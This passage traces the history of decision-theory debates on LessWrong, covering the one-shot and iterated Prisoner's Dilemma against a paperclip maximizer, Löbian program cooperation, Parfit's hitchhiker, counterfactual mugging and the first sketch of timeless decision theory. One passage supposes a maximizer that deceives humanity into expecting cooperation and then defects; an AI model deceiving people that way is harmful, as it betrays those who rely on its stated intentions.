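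Hanson pointed out in the comments that the numbers in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate. He said that most textbooks get this right but students keep misunderstanding it, and that he would still start an introductory course with the prisoners because beginners need a simple example. Yudkowsky didn't dispute what the numbers mean, but argued that students will keep thinking of them as money or years until they see an example in which those really are all that matters. When a reader agreed with him that humanity should defect, he replied that he hadn't said he would defect.

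If we count only lives, EDT recommends cooperating here only when q, again the probability that the other side matches our choice, is above 75%. Cooperating saves 2q billion people on average, and defecting saves q + 3(1 − q) billion. The threshold is higher than in Lewis's game because defecting gains a billion lives, as many as mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection. In Lewis's game, defecting gains only $1,000, while mutual cooperation pays $999,000 more than mutual defection.

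### A hundred rounds

The next day Yudkowsky posted *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* for readers who thought it rational to defect. In this version, humanity and the maximizer play exactly 100 rounds, with millions of lives at stake in each round instead of billions. Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move. It relies on the threat of later punishment to deter defection, and a known last round removes that threat.

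Two players who follow classical game theory will both defect in round 100, because nobody can punish a defection then. They know this will happen regardless of what they do in round 99, so they have no reason to cooperate in that round either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The players therefore save 100 million people instead of the 200 million they would have saved by cooperating throughout.

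Yudkowsky asked whether anyone really thought this was the rational way to play. One reader advised him to cooperate for a time and then defect in round 100, since cooperating in the last round would kill a million people for no benefit. That is good advice against an opponent who is certain to play tit for tat. But a maximizer that foresees the last defection has no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

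The argument fails if nobody knows which round will be the last. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses Lewis's comparison to apply this result to Newcomb's problem. He concludes that you should take one box if you face the problem an indefinite number of times, and both if you face it only once. His conclusion about the single case supports the causal theorist, but it assumes that players should defect in a single dilemma, which one-boxers have no obvious reason to grant.

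### Cooperating because you are alike

The main argument for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. Two perfectly rational players who know they are in identical positions will either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later writer, Howard, who compared the players to two good students working out the same sum.

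The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) tried the game on twenty friends. Each sent him one move, C or D, to be played against all nineteen others, and *Scientific American* paid the winnings. Two cooperators earned $3 each, so each player would have made $57 if everyone had cooperated. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, although all twenty were in the same position and had read the same letter from him.

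On Overcoming Bias, a reader called simpleton applied the argument to the paperclip maximizer. If each side chooses by a perfectly rational procedure and can verify that the other does too, simpleton argued, their choices are the outputs of equivalent computations, so each side can infer the other's choice from its own. Allan Crossman objected that this would matter only if they believed that one decision somehow caused the other. In reply, simpleton said that when a computer finds that an enormous number is prime, you can conclude that an identical computer a light year away will find the same, although neither result causes the other.

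Crossman conceded that two perfectly rational players who could verify each other's rationality might know that they would make the same choice. But he saw no reason to think that humanity and the maximizer were like that. The maximizer gets more paperclips by defecting, whether it expects us to cooperate or defect. His objection seems right for the story as Yudkowsky told it, since nothing in it makes the two sides reason alike.

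Under CDT, even a perfect likeness between the players doesn't justify cooperating. Leslie (1991) described a person who acts alongside a perfect double as "quasi-causing" what the double does, but CDT counts only ordinary causes. When Yudkowsky used the symmetry argument in July 2009, a reader asked why anyone needed a new decision theory if symmetry already solved the dilemma. The reply was that CDT doesn't permit that argument. A causal agent might prove that its double will make the same choice, but it still holds the double's choice fixed while comparing its own options.

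Other readers doubted that people could ever have the proof. One wrote that "I believe X to be like me" doesn't imply "whatever I decide, X will decide also" without more certainty about X than is possible with humans. Someone replied that the theory was mainly for AIs dealing with other AIs, though it might apply to people who had trained in the same way of reasoning. *Notes on Can you control the past* makes the requirement a little easier to meet, because the players need to share only a decision procedure, as do you and Omicron's model of you.

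A related objection was that players can follow the same strategy and still act differently. If each tosses a fair coin, their choices will differ half the time. But a player has little reason to choose at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

One reader proposed a test with small sums. Two players pay $5 each for ten rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 75 cents a round, and if both defect, each gets 25 cents. If only one defects, he gets a dollar and the other gets nothing. In classical game theory both players defect throughout and end up with $2.50 each. The reader then named Yudkowsky as the opponent, and somebody said he would be shocked to end up with anything but $7.50. The sceptic about likeness replied that he would trust it less as the stakes rose. If his opponent were a copy of himself and he didn't know it, he would "defeat myself exactly when it matters". Someone answered that people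 whose choice changes with the stakes cooperate partly because they like being cooperators, and that this feeling doesn't grow with the payoffs. Yudkowsky meant his alien opponent to remove motives of that kind.

Wei Dai identified the difficulty more exactly in a LessWrong post of April 2009 comparing Newcomb's problem with the one-shot dilemma. By then he was willing to take one box but not yet to cooperate. He argued that the analogy fails because the maximizer has a reason to deceive you. It does best if you believe that it will cooperate exactly when you do, and it then defects. You therefore have to use resources to check, and if checking uses more than you would gain from cooperation, cooperation isn't possible. In Newcomb's problem nobody has to check, because the story stipulates that Omega will see through any deception.

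By this reasoning, higher stakes matter because they justify more checking, which is a better reason than nerves. Mutual cooperation with the maximizer would save a billion more people than mutual defection, enough to justify a great deal of checking. In the ten-round game, the same difference is worth 50 cents a round. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ and might make the dilemma's logical structure more complicated. He suggested that a player who spends effort looking for a way to defect could be treated as already defecting, or as defecting with some probability.

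### When each choice depends on the other

Removing deception leaves another difficulty, which Yudkowsky described in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. Suppose that both players can predict each other perfectly. If the other player will cooperate regardless of what you do, you gain by defecting. So you want to cooperate only if she will cooperate when she predicts that you will and defect otherwise. But she reasons the same way about you. Whether you will cooperate depends on how her choice depends on yours, which depends on how yours depends on hers, and so on without end.

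This regress doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because Omega's behaviour depends only on the choice it predicts. Yudkowsky said that his unpublished theory could handle any problem of that form. It could also handle the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who expects the other to do the same can skip the regress and compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. He had no general method for cases where many players have different options and everyone wants to respond to how the others respond.

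One reader wondered whether a general method was possible, since it might amount to solving the halting problem, which is determining whether any given program will ever stop. Another replied that this would be true if the opponents could be arbitrary programs, but that here the regress comes from "a simple starting point that keeps passing the recursive buck".

In an earlier LessWrong post, *Re-formalizing PD*, cousin_it had avoided the regress by using programs that refer to their own code. He later called this a "quine trick", after the name for a program that prints its own source code. A program written with the same technique can compare itself with an opponent whose code it can read, and follow a rule such as:

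1. If the opponent's code is identical to mine, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

Comparing two texts takes a limited number of steps and requires no prediction, so the regress never starts. The rule also gives neither player a reason to switch programs. If the maximizer runs this program, humanity can save 2 billion people by running it too. If humanity ran any other program, the maximizer would defect, and humanity could save at most 1 billion.

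This program would defect against a copy of itself with one extra space, and players who had never been in contact would be unlikely to choose exactly the same text. LaVictoire and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs can cooperate without being nearly identical. One such program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two programs of this kind will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. By this theorem, if you can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, you can prove S itself.

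Let S be the statement "both agents cooperate". If S is provable, each agent will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true. The agents can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and both agents cooperate.

Cases in which the players have different options remain harder. cousin_it thought the difficulty was in defining a fair division of the gains, not in self-reference. He expected the quine trick to work there too if everyone accepted some procedure for dividing the gains.

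### The hitchhiker and the driver

Parfit's hitchhiker involves no regress, because only one person makes a prediction. In Yudkowsky's version from July 2009, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops beside you. He is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is extremely good at reading tiny facial movements, and you are both perfectly selfish. He will take you to town if it is in his interest, and asks whether you will give him $100 from a cash machine when you get there.

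A causal reasoner in the desert can predict what he will do at the cash machine. The ride will be over by then, and paying for it will just cost him $100, so he won't pay. He still says he will, because he will die if Ekman doesn't believe him. Ekman sees that he is lying and drives away. The traveller would gladly bind himself to pay, but he has no way to do it, and he can't become the kind of person who pays just by sincerely wishing to be.

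To compare the two dispositions, let V be the value of your life to you in dollars, and p the probability that the driver correctly predicts what you will do. Before he decides whether to take you, the expected values are:

- If you would pay in town: p × (V − $100).
- If you would not pay: (1 − p) × V.

If V is $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time, being someone who would pay is worth $989,901 on average, compared with $10,000 for someone who would not. Being someone who would pay is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.0025% of the time.

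So far the case resembles Newcomb's problem, with the traveller's life in place of the million and the $100 in place of the $1,000. But a player facing Omega's boxes doesn't know whether the million is there, while the traveller at the cash machine already knows that the driver has rescued him. He should therefore keep the money under EDT as well as CDT, as in Gibbard and Harper's case, where the player sees the million before deciding about the $1,000. A follower of either theory who can't bind himself in advance will fail to convince a driver who is good enough at predicting whether he will pay.

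That makes the hitchhiker's choice more like a Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were following EDT. After discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent, although EDT recommends taking both. They had been thinking about the advantages of committing to one-boxing. The advantages of commitment also explain why someone might pay the driver.

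One reader asked why the traveller couldn't sign a contract. A contract would make it expensive to keep the $100, just as betting a friend that you will one-box makes it expensive to two-box. The traveller would also pay if he valued keeping his word at more than $100. The story rules out that motive by making him perfectly selfish, much as making the opponent a paperclip maximizer rules out sympathy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

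Another reader asked whether the hitchhiker's problem was the same as Kavka's toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a billionaire will pay you tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before you are due to drink, so you will have no reason to drink. The answer was that the two are very similar, but that Kavka's puzzle is about whether you can intend to do something when you also intend to change your mind, while the hitchhiker's problem is about another person's prediction.

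The hitchhiker also differs from a player with transparent boxes, who may see that the second box is empty and still has to choose. A traveller left behind never reaches the cash machine, so only those who have already been rescued decide whether to pay. If the driver never makes a mistake, every traveller he rescues will pay. If he is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred non-payers will get a ride and keep the $100, and the other ninety-nine will die in the desert.

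## Counterfactual mugging

On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a problem on LessWrong in which the person asked to pay has received nothing and never will, unlike the traveller who pays the driver at the cash machine for a ride he has already had.

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, so it is asking you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega is completely honest, and it can work out what you would do in a situation that never arises. Your decision has no other consequences.

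Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | gain $10,000 | lose $100 | gain $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The average gain from paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Paying would be the better policy even if the chance of heads were only a little over 1 in 101. With a fair coin, it would also be better if Omega sometimes made mistakes, as long as Omega predicted payers and refusers equally well and was right more than 50.5% of the time.

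These figures all describe your position before the toss. By the time Omega speaks to you, the coin has landed tails, and you are only choosing whether to lose $100. You should refuse under CDT because paying causes nothing good. You should also refuse under EDT, since you already know the coin landed tails and paying can't be good news about the $10,000. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* agrees that you should refuse under both theories. Following EDT gets you a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, but EDT doesn't support paying Omega here.

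### What Nesov ruled out

Someone who feels inclined to pay can usually find an ordinary reason for doing so. Nesov removed three of them.

The first is precommitment. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused to pay Omega the $100. Paying would then leave you $900 better off than refusing. But you hear about the game only after the coin toss.

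If Omega kept coming back, paying today might improve your chance of getting $10,000 next time, and according to the wiki, even CDT would then seem to recommend paying. Nesov ruled this out by stipulating that you will never see Omega again.

The third reason to pay comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the coin toss depends on such an event, the coin lands heads in another branch, and your $100 earns $10,000 for another version of you. One LessWrong reader gave this reason for paying. Nesov therefore specified a deterministic coin that lands the same way in almost every branch, so that practically no version of you gets the money.

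Some readers complained that a deterministic coin isn't fair, especially if Omega can foresee the result. One reply was that the odds need to be even only from your point of view. Omega could predict the result of a toss it will make in a thousand years and ask for the $100 today. But its decision to offer the game must not depend on what it knows about the coin. If it played only when it foresaw tails, nobody would receive $10,000, and payers would just lose $100.

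### Being what you would have wanted to be

The main argument for paying starts with the case where the coin lands heads. One reader imagined Omega apologising that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. So while both results are still possible, you should want to be that sort of person, and if you want that, you should pay when the coin lands tails.

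Another reader swapped the sums to show that regret alone doesn't justify paying. Suppose the coin lands heads, and Omega says it would have given you $100 but didn't because you would have refused to pay $10,000 on tails. You would wish you were a payer in this case too, although with a fair coin that policy loses $4,950 on average. The argument for paying therefore has to weigh both outcomes by their odds.

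The LessWrong member MBlume turned the argument into a rule that you should do whatever your past self would have precommitted to doing, given perfect knowledge and your present preferences. Nesov's scenario gives you no chance to sign a contract in advance, but someone who follows this rule doesn't need one.

Someone tested the rule with a case in which Omega says that a quirk in your neurology would have made you agree to bet $100 against $46.32 on the coin, and that you would have lost. Another person replied that you should not pay, explaining that they cared about the answer to 2 + 2, not about what a particular calculator displays. So the rule has to refer to commitments that were worth making, which may differ from the ones you would actually have made.

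Another reader offered a version without Omega. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You aren't there, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people who replied thought you should pay him, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you have reasons to repay Bob that don't apply to Omega. He is a friend, and you want him to do you similar favours in future. Also, if you were someone who wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket, it isn't clear that he would have withheld a winning one from you.

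A causal reasoner might instead pay because they could be Omega's simulation. If Omega simulates you only when the coin lands heads, then when you hear "tails" you are equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Paying as the simulation causes the original to receive $10,000, and paying as the original loses $100, so the expected gain under CDT is again $4,950. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* later made a similar argument for both one-boxing and paying the mugger, because a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. As in Newcomb's problem, the argument also requires the simulation to care about the original's money. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, it requires Omega to tell the simulation that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. If Omega is honest even with simulations, anyone who hears "tails" can conclude that they are the original.

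### No benefit remains

Opponents of paying thought that the argument for it ignored what you have learned. One wrote that rationalists should update on new information, so it is irrational to act like an earlier self who didn't know how the coin would land. Precommitting was a good idea when the odds were even, but paying now is a different act with different odds. To another, it seemed natural to decide from the state of knowledge you are actually in, which also wins, "at least in this world".

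That remark uses Yudkowsky's slogan against his allies. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers visibly end up rich, but among people whom Omega asks for $100, those who refuse end up with more money. Payers come out ahead only if you also count people whose coins landed heads, and there are none because Nesov's coin is tossed only once. Nesov had anticipated this, ending his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely "counterfactual benefit" is an example of winning.

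A sceptical commenter reduced the dispute to two programming tasks. In the first, you write a program that prints 0 or 1, and you lose $100 if it prints 1. In the second, printing 1 gives you equal chances of gaining $10,000 and losing $100. Learning the result of the coin toss moves you from the second task to the first. The best program prints 0 in the first task and 1 in the second, and the sceptic saw no reason why one program should be best for both.

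Nesov replied that any program you could write after the toss could have been included in an earlier one, as an instruction to follow if the coin landed tails. He thought you are already running such a conditional program when Omega arrives, even if you have never thought about it. The sceptic could accept this and still ask why the conditional program should be judged by the odds before the toss. When asked for a mathematical formulation showing that the theory had a nontrivial use, Nesov said it was work in progress.

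Other readers proposed a version with higher stakes, in which Omega would have explained how to build a friendly AI on heads, but asks you to murder 15 people on tails. Some said they would do it. One objection was that anyone who seems to be in this situation is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. That is a good reason to refuse, but it leaves open what to do if Omega is real. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky argued that most people would agree to pay if such requests from Omega were a regular part of the environment. That may be true, but it brings back the repetition that Nesov had removed.

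### A being that rewards refusers

A reader whom later comments identify as Caspian invented an opposite to Omega called No-mega. It predicts whether you would have paid Omega if you had never met No-mega. Without asking you anything or offering you a choice, it gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. Being disposed to pay, which Omega rewards, therefore makes you miss out on No-mega's $10,000.

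Caspian then put both beings in a box. With probability p, No-mega comes out when you open it. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. You can commit yourself before opening the box, and the expected values are:

- Pay Omega if asked: (1 − p) × $4,950.
- Refuse Omega if asked: p × $10,000.

Paying is the better policy if $4,950 is greater than p × $14,950, so p must be below 99/299, or about 33%. A commenter got 9/29, about 31%, by entering the loss on tails as $1,000 instead of $100.

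Yudkowsky answered that it depends on what No-mega predicts. If it predicts what he would do knowing about No-mega, he can take that into account and collect the $10,000. If it predicts what he would do without knowing, he would have had no reason to refuse Omega, and he gets nothing. Nesov said that you commit only to paying in exactly the situation he had described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. This is a good answer to ordinary muggers, but not to No-mega, which penalises people for paying in exactly that situation.

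Several readers thought No-mega irrelevant because Omega's appearance is given in the problem, while No-mega is as unlikely as ever. A critic replied that if payers may use the news that Omega exists, they have no reason to ignore the news that the coin landed tails. If they must instead judge their policy from before any news, the critic argued, they have to include every being they might have met, each with its original probability.

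The critic is right about the second option, but No-mega still isn't a reason to refuse. If you judge the choice as you would have before hearing any news, you also have to include a third being, which pays $10,000 to people who would have paid Omega. A commenter called it Metanomega and thought it about as likely as No-mega. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, leaving only Omega's offer to consider, and paying is the better policy. That conclusion depends on an assumption about which beings are probable, which is missing from Nesov's calculation of $4,950.

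### Drescher's transparent boxes and Korff's beggar

Two people had described similar problems before Nesov. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), a book about how choice and ethics fit into a mechanical universe, includes the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

In the transparent Newcomb's problem, Omega can't simply fill box B if the player will take only that box and leave it empty otherwise. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that a player might take both boxes on seeing box B full but only box B on seeing it empty. Omega would break the rule whether it filled the box for this player or left it empty. Drescher explained on LessWrong that his predictor works out only what you would do if you saw the million. This player would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves box B empty and its prediction is correct.

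Suppose that Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time, and that anyone who sees an empty box B takes the $1,000. A player who would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million in box B averages $990,010, while one who would take both boxes averages $11,000.

Leaving the $1,000 is easier to defend than paying Nesov's Omega. According to Arbital, an agent using timeless decision theory leaves it even without a special rule for ignoring what it has seen. The agent reasons that if its way of deciding had led it to take both boxes, box B would have been empty. In the counterfactual mugging, the same agent knows the coin landed tails, and a different way of deciding would not have changed that.

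Another LessWrong variant removes the coin flip. Omega gives you $1,000 if it predicts that you would pay it $100 when asked, and asks you for $100 if it predicts that you wouldn't. If Omega is never wrong, the people it asks always refuse. This is closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who predicts reliably never rescues anyone who would not pay.

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* cites a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran of a problem with the same structure as Nesov's. Easwaran had heard it from Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley. Every day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. He can give the beggar a penny. The god gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given a beggar a penny that day. A selfish traveller who has met the beggar seems to have no reason to give him anything.

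Von Korff's solution was to plan all your future decisions to maximize their expected value as judged now, and then keep to the plan. Given a reasonable estimate of the chance of meeting a god, the plan includes giving the penny. He added that if people could get food only this way, everyone would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread quickly. That makes giving easier to accept, but it depends on daily meetings with many people watching, which Nesov's player doesn't have.

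### Which probability should count?

Yudkowsky included a version of the problem in his list of unsolved difficulties on 20 July 2009. He reversed the sides of the coin and raised the stakes, so that Omega asks for $1,000 on heads and would have paid $1,000,000 on tails. With these amounts, the policy of paying is worth $499,500 on average. He first credited the problem to Drescher, then added a correction that Nesov had invented this form independently.

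He thought "yes" was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did, but he couldn't describe this formally.

One reader replied that an AI could keep the $1,000 the first time and then rewrite itself to pay in every later game. A causal agent would do this, just as it would make an exception for predictions made before its rewrite.

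Even if you should ignore how the coin landed, you still have to decide what else to ignore. MBlume had noted in March that a past self with "perfect knowledge" would have known that the coin would land tails and would never have agreed to pay. MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), also posted on 20 July, replaces the coin with an urn holding either a red or a blue marble. Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red, provided that you would have given it 1,000 if the marble were blue. It now tells you that the marble is blue.

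With equal stakes, the policy of paying is worth (2r − 1) × 1,000, where r is the probability of red. But you have been studying the urn for years, and your estimate of r has gone up and down. Paying is worth 200 units if r is 60%, and −200 if it is 40%. A prediction market has also been running on the same question without your knowledge, and Omega shows you its prices over the past few years. MBlume asked which of these probabilities you should use. The choice matters little in Nesov's original problem, because paying is the better policy for any probability of heads above about 1%.

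One reader gave the usual advice to use all the information you have, which now includes the colour of the marble, so r is zero and nobody should pay. Another said that what you learn from Omega's announcement doesn't count, and compared the problem to hindsight bias in legal practice. This rules out judging from the present moment but doesn't specify which earlier moment to use. A third thought payers had only tried both answers and picked the consistent one, and that they needed a theory that states what quantity they are maximising. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai sketched the following month, avoids choosing among the estimates by judging every response as it would look before any evidence arrived.

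### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In a follow-up on 5 September 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks you for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on learning that it was even. Nesov thought the same reasoning should apply to both cases. He considered the apparent difference between them, that only the coin could have turned out otherwise, an illusion.

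He had to explain how Omega could predict your behaviour in an impossible situation. His example uses the next digit, which is 5, so this time Omega is deciding whether to pay you. Suppose your program tells you to hand over $100 only if the digit is odd. If Omega ran the program unchanged, the program would calculate the digit, find it odd and hand over the money. Omega would then wrongly predict that you would pay if the digit were even. Omega therefore replaces the result of the test for an odd digit with "false" before running the program. The altered program hands over nothing, so you don't get the $10,000.

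A commenter asked whether the same operation would work for "0 is even". Omega would have to find out what you would do if 0 were odd, and the commenter could see no objective answer, since the result would depend on how Omega's program made the change. The commenter argued that if such cases count, no way of deciding is reflectively consistent for all of them. Nesov replied that the two cases differed in difficulty. A mind keeps its knowledge of a distant digit of pi in one place, where Omega can replace it, but its knowledge that 0 is even affects almost everything else it knows about numbers.

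The commenter did think one version had a definite answer. Omega could ask what you would do if someone *told* you the digit was even, and run your program unaltered with that message as its input, as it would with a coin. This works well if you can't calculate the digit yourself, but less well if you can, because you might notice that the message was false.

An agent that can't calculate the digit is in much the same position as someone waiting for a coin to land. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) calls such an agent "stupid" and holds that it should agree to pay. It is harder to say what the agent would want a more intelligent successor to do. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi writes a program that can calculate it and will face Omega on the AI's behalf. The AI only has to decide whether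 the program should pay if asked. For the AI, a program that pays is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so it writes one. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes more intelligent should keep paying even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

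## The first sketches of a new decision theory

Yudkowsky had no theory under which you should pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, but he claimed to have one for most of the other dilemmas. He had been mentioning it since January 2008, when he said it would take a small book to write up. For the next year and a half, readers knew much of what it recommended but almost nothing about how it worked.

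In August 2009 he explained that he had been saving the main idea for a PhD thesis or some other publication, because he thought anyone who had it would soon work out the rest. He had also been using it to test would-be AI researchers. He would show them some Newcomblike problems, explain why the classical theories fail for a self-modifying AI, and ask them to find the solution that he knew existed. In about August 2008 he asked Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk to attempt Newcomb's problem together, partly to see whether outsiders would arrive at his theory independently, although Salamon noted that his posts had already given them substantial clues.

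Other readers complained that they couldn't assess a theory they hadn't seen. One noticed that commenters on Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* were discussing timeless decision theory (TDT) as if it were real, when it existed only in Yudkowsky's unpublished material. The reader asked what anyone except Yudkowsky thought they were talking about.

Dai wrote his post partly because he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. He asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August 2009 with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-prepared reader could rebuild the theory.

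### One plan for every situation

A reader had sketched a theory four months earlier. This was the commenter under *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* who suggested that an agent should always do what its best possible advance commitment would require. The comment also outlines the calculation. The agent maximises expected utility only once, over all possible states of the world, and the result is a plan with an act for every observation it might make. Let P(w) be the probability of a state w before the agent has observed anything, and u(w, plan) the utility of that state to an agent with that plan:

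- Value of a plan = sum over all w of P(w) × u(w, plan).

When the agent later observes something, it looks up the corresponding act in the best plan without changing its probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian agent would first discard the states that the observation rules out, rescale the probabilities of the others, and maximise again. The agent pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging because it adopted its plan when heads and tails were equally likely, and it doesn't revise the plan after learning that the coin landed tails.

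Nobody could run this calculation literally in a complicated world. With only ten possible observations and two acts, there are already 2¹⁰, or 1,024, plans.

Another reader objected that observations can tell you which observer you are, and that different observers can have different utility functions. The reader seems to have meant the copying case from the same thread, in which you want the chooser to pick option B until you find out that you are the chooser.

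The first commenter replied that taking part in a copying experiment is just more data, and that the plan can have an entry for it. This explains how the plan can cover copies, but not why a copy should keep serving the interests of the person who made the plan. The calculation depends on a single utility function from the start, and the commenter just requires the agent to keep it.

It also leaves open how the world depends on the plan. The commenter thought the theory wouldn't need to define causality. If Omega reads the plan after the agent adopts it, ordinary causation is enough, since the plan affects what Omega does. But suppose a program identical to the agent has been running on another planet for years. The plan the agent adopts here has no effect there, yet the two programs will give the same answer to the same question. Yudkowsky's theory was an attempt to represent that connection.

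### Two calculators

TDT uses causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable is a node, and arrows run to it from its direct causes, called its parents. Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) gives a simple example in which the season affects whether it is sunny at the beach, and the sunshine and the day of the week together affect how many people go.

Suppose last Wednesday was cloudy and you want to know how many people would have gone if it had been sunny. You set the "sunny" node to "yes", cut the arrow that leads into it from the season, keep the day as Wednesday and recalculate the number of people. Pearl's followers call this surgery. The probabilities for the season don't change, because making the day sunny wouldn't affect the season. If you had instead learned that the day was sunny, you would have raised your estimate that it was summer. CDT evaluates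 an act by surgery, while EDT treats the act as something you have learned.

These graphs also show when two variables should be independent. Once you know everything about a variable's direct causes, learning about its more distant causes gives you no further information about it. Yudkowsky argued that this rule fails for computations. Imagine calculators on Mars and Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. You know the exact initial state of each but haven't done the multiplication. By the usual rule, your remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. But if someone tells you that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus calculator shows it too.

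You can draw that conclusion without any signal passing between the planets, just as you could with two envelopes that someone filled on Earth and sent to different planets. The envelopes have a common cause in the past, which the graph can include. The calculators also behave as though they had a common cause, even after you account for everything physical. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the result of the multiplication itself, with an arrow to each display.

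You can reason up these arrows as well as down. If calculators sometimes make mistakes, and two show 56,088 while a third shows 56,086, you will suspect the third. If you first thought the two answers equally likely, and each calculator has a 1% chance of showing the wrong one, the odds in favour of 56,088 are 0.99² × 0.01 to 0.01² × 0.99, or 99 to 1. You are estimating a mathematical fact the way you might estimate a temperature from three thermometers.

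### The formula

A person or an AI choosing between acts is also carrying out a computation. Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of TDT is to choose as though you controlled the output of that computation wherever it occurs, including in simulations of you. The formula tells you to choose the act A for which this sum is largest:

- Sum over all O of Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe).

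The symbols mean:

- **A** is one of the available acts.
- **O** is a possible outcome, and **Utility(O)** is how much the agent wants it.
- **This computation** is the one that evaluates the formula and picks A.
- **□→** stands for "if it were so, then". To find the probability of O, you set the node for this computation's output to A by surgery and follow the arrows.
- **Rest of universe**, after the vertical bar, is everything else that you hold as given.

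Apart from "this computation", the formula is very close to CDT. A causal theorist performs surgery on the physical act, whereas Yudkowsky performs it on the mathematical result that determines the act, so the act changes along with anything else that depends on that result.

The words "this computation" make the formula refer to itself, which can be done with the technique that lets a program print its own source code. The agent supposes each possible output in turn, compares the consequences, and returns the output whose consequences are best. It doesn't run itself to find out what it would choose, because that run would contain another run, and so on without end.

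Before the surgery, the agent accounts for what it knows about the starting state of its own computation, including influences such as upbringing. Yudkowsky had already written on Overcoming Bias that such influences determine who chooses, while the choice is up to that person. He now said that TDT had been the hidden background to those posts, and that stating it explicitly removes the last confusion about free will. This is a very large claim, and he only briefly explains how the two steps correspond to the two halves of that earlier claim.

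### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion on a graph

For Newcomb's problem, the graph has these arrows:

- from the output of your computation to your choice;
- from the output of your computation to Omega's prediction, and from there to the contents of box B;
- from your choice and the contents of box B to your winnings.

Under CDT, you set your choice and cut the arrow leading into it. Your choice doesn't cause the prediction, so the prediction stays the same, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever is in box B. Under TDT, you set the output of the computation, which changes both your choice and Omega's prediction. If Omega is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. This doesn't require backward causation, because the arrow to the prediction starts at a mathematical result rather than at your physical choice.

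Yudkowsky also thought that surgery on the choice leads to bad forecasts. Suppose that Omega is always right and half of all players take one box, so that box B holds the million half the time. A two-boxer who applies surgery to his own choice still gives box B a one-half chance of holding the million. He expects $1,000 plus half of $1,000,000, or $501,000, and gets $1,000. This is an objection to using surgery to forecast one's winnings. But causal theorists can reserve surgery for comparing the acts, and forecast in the ordinary way from what they know about themselves.

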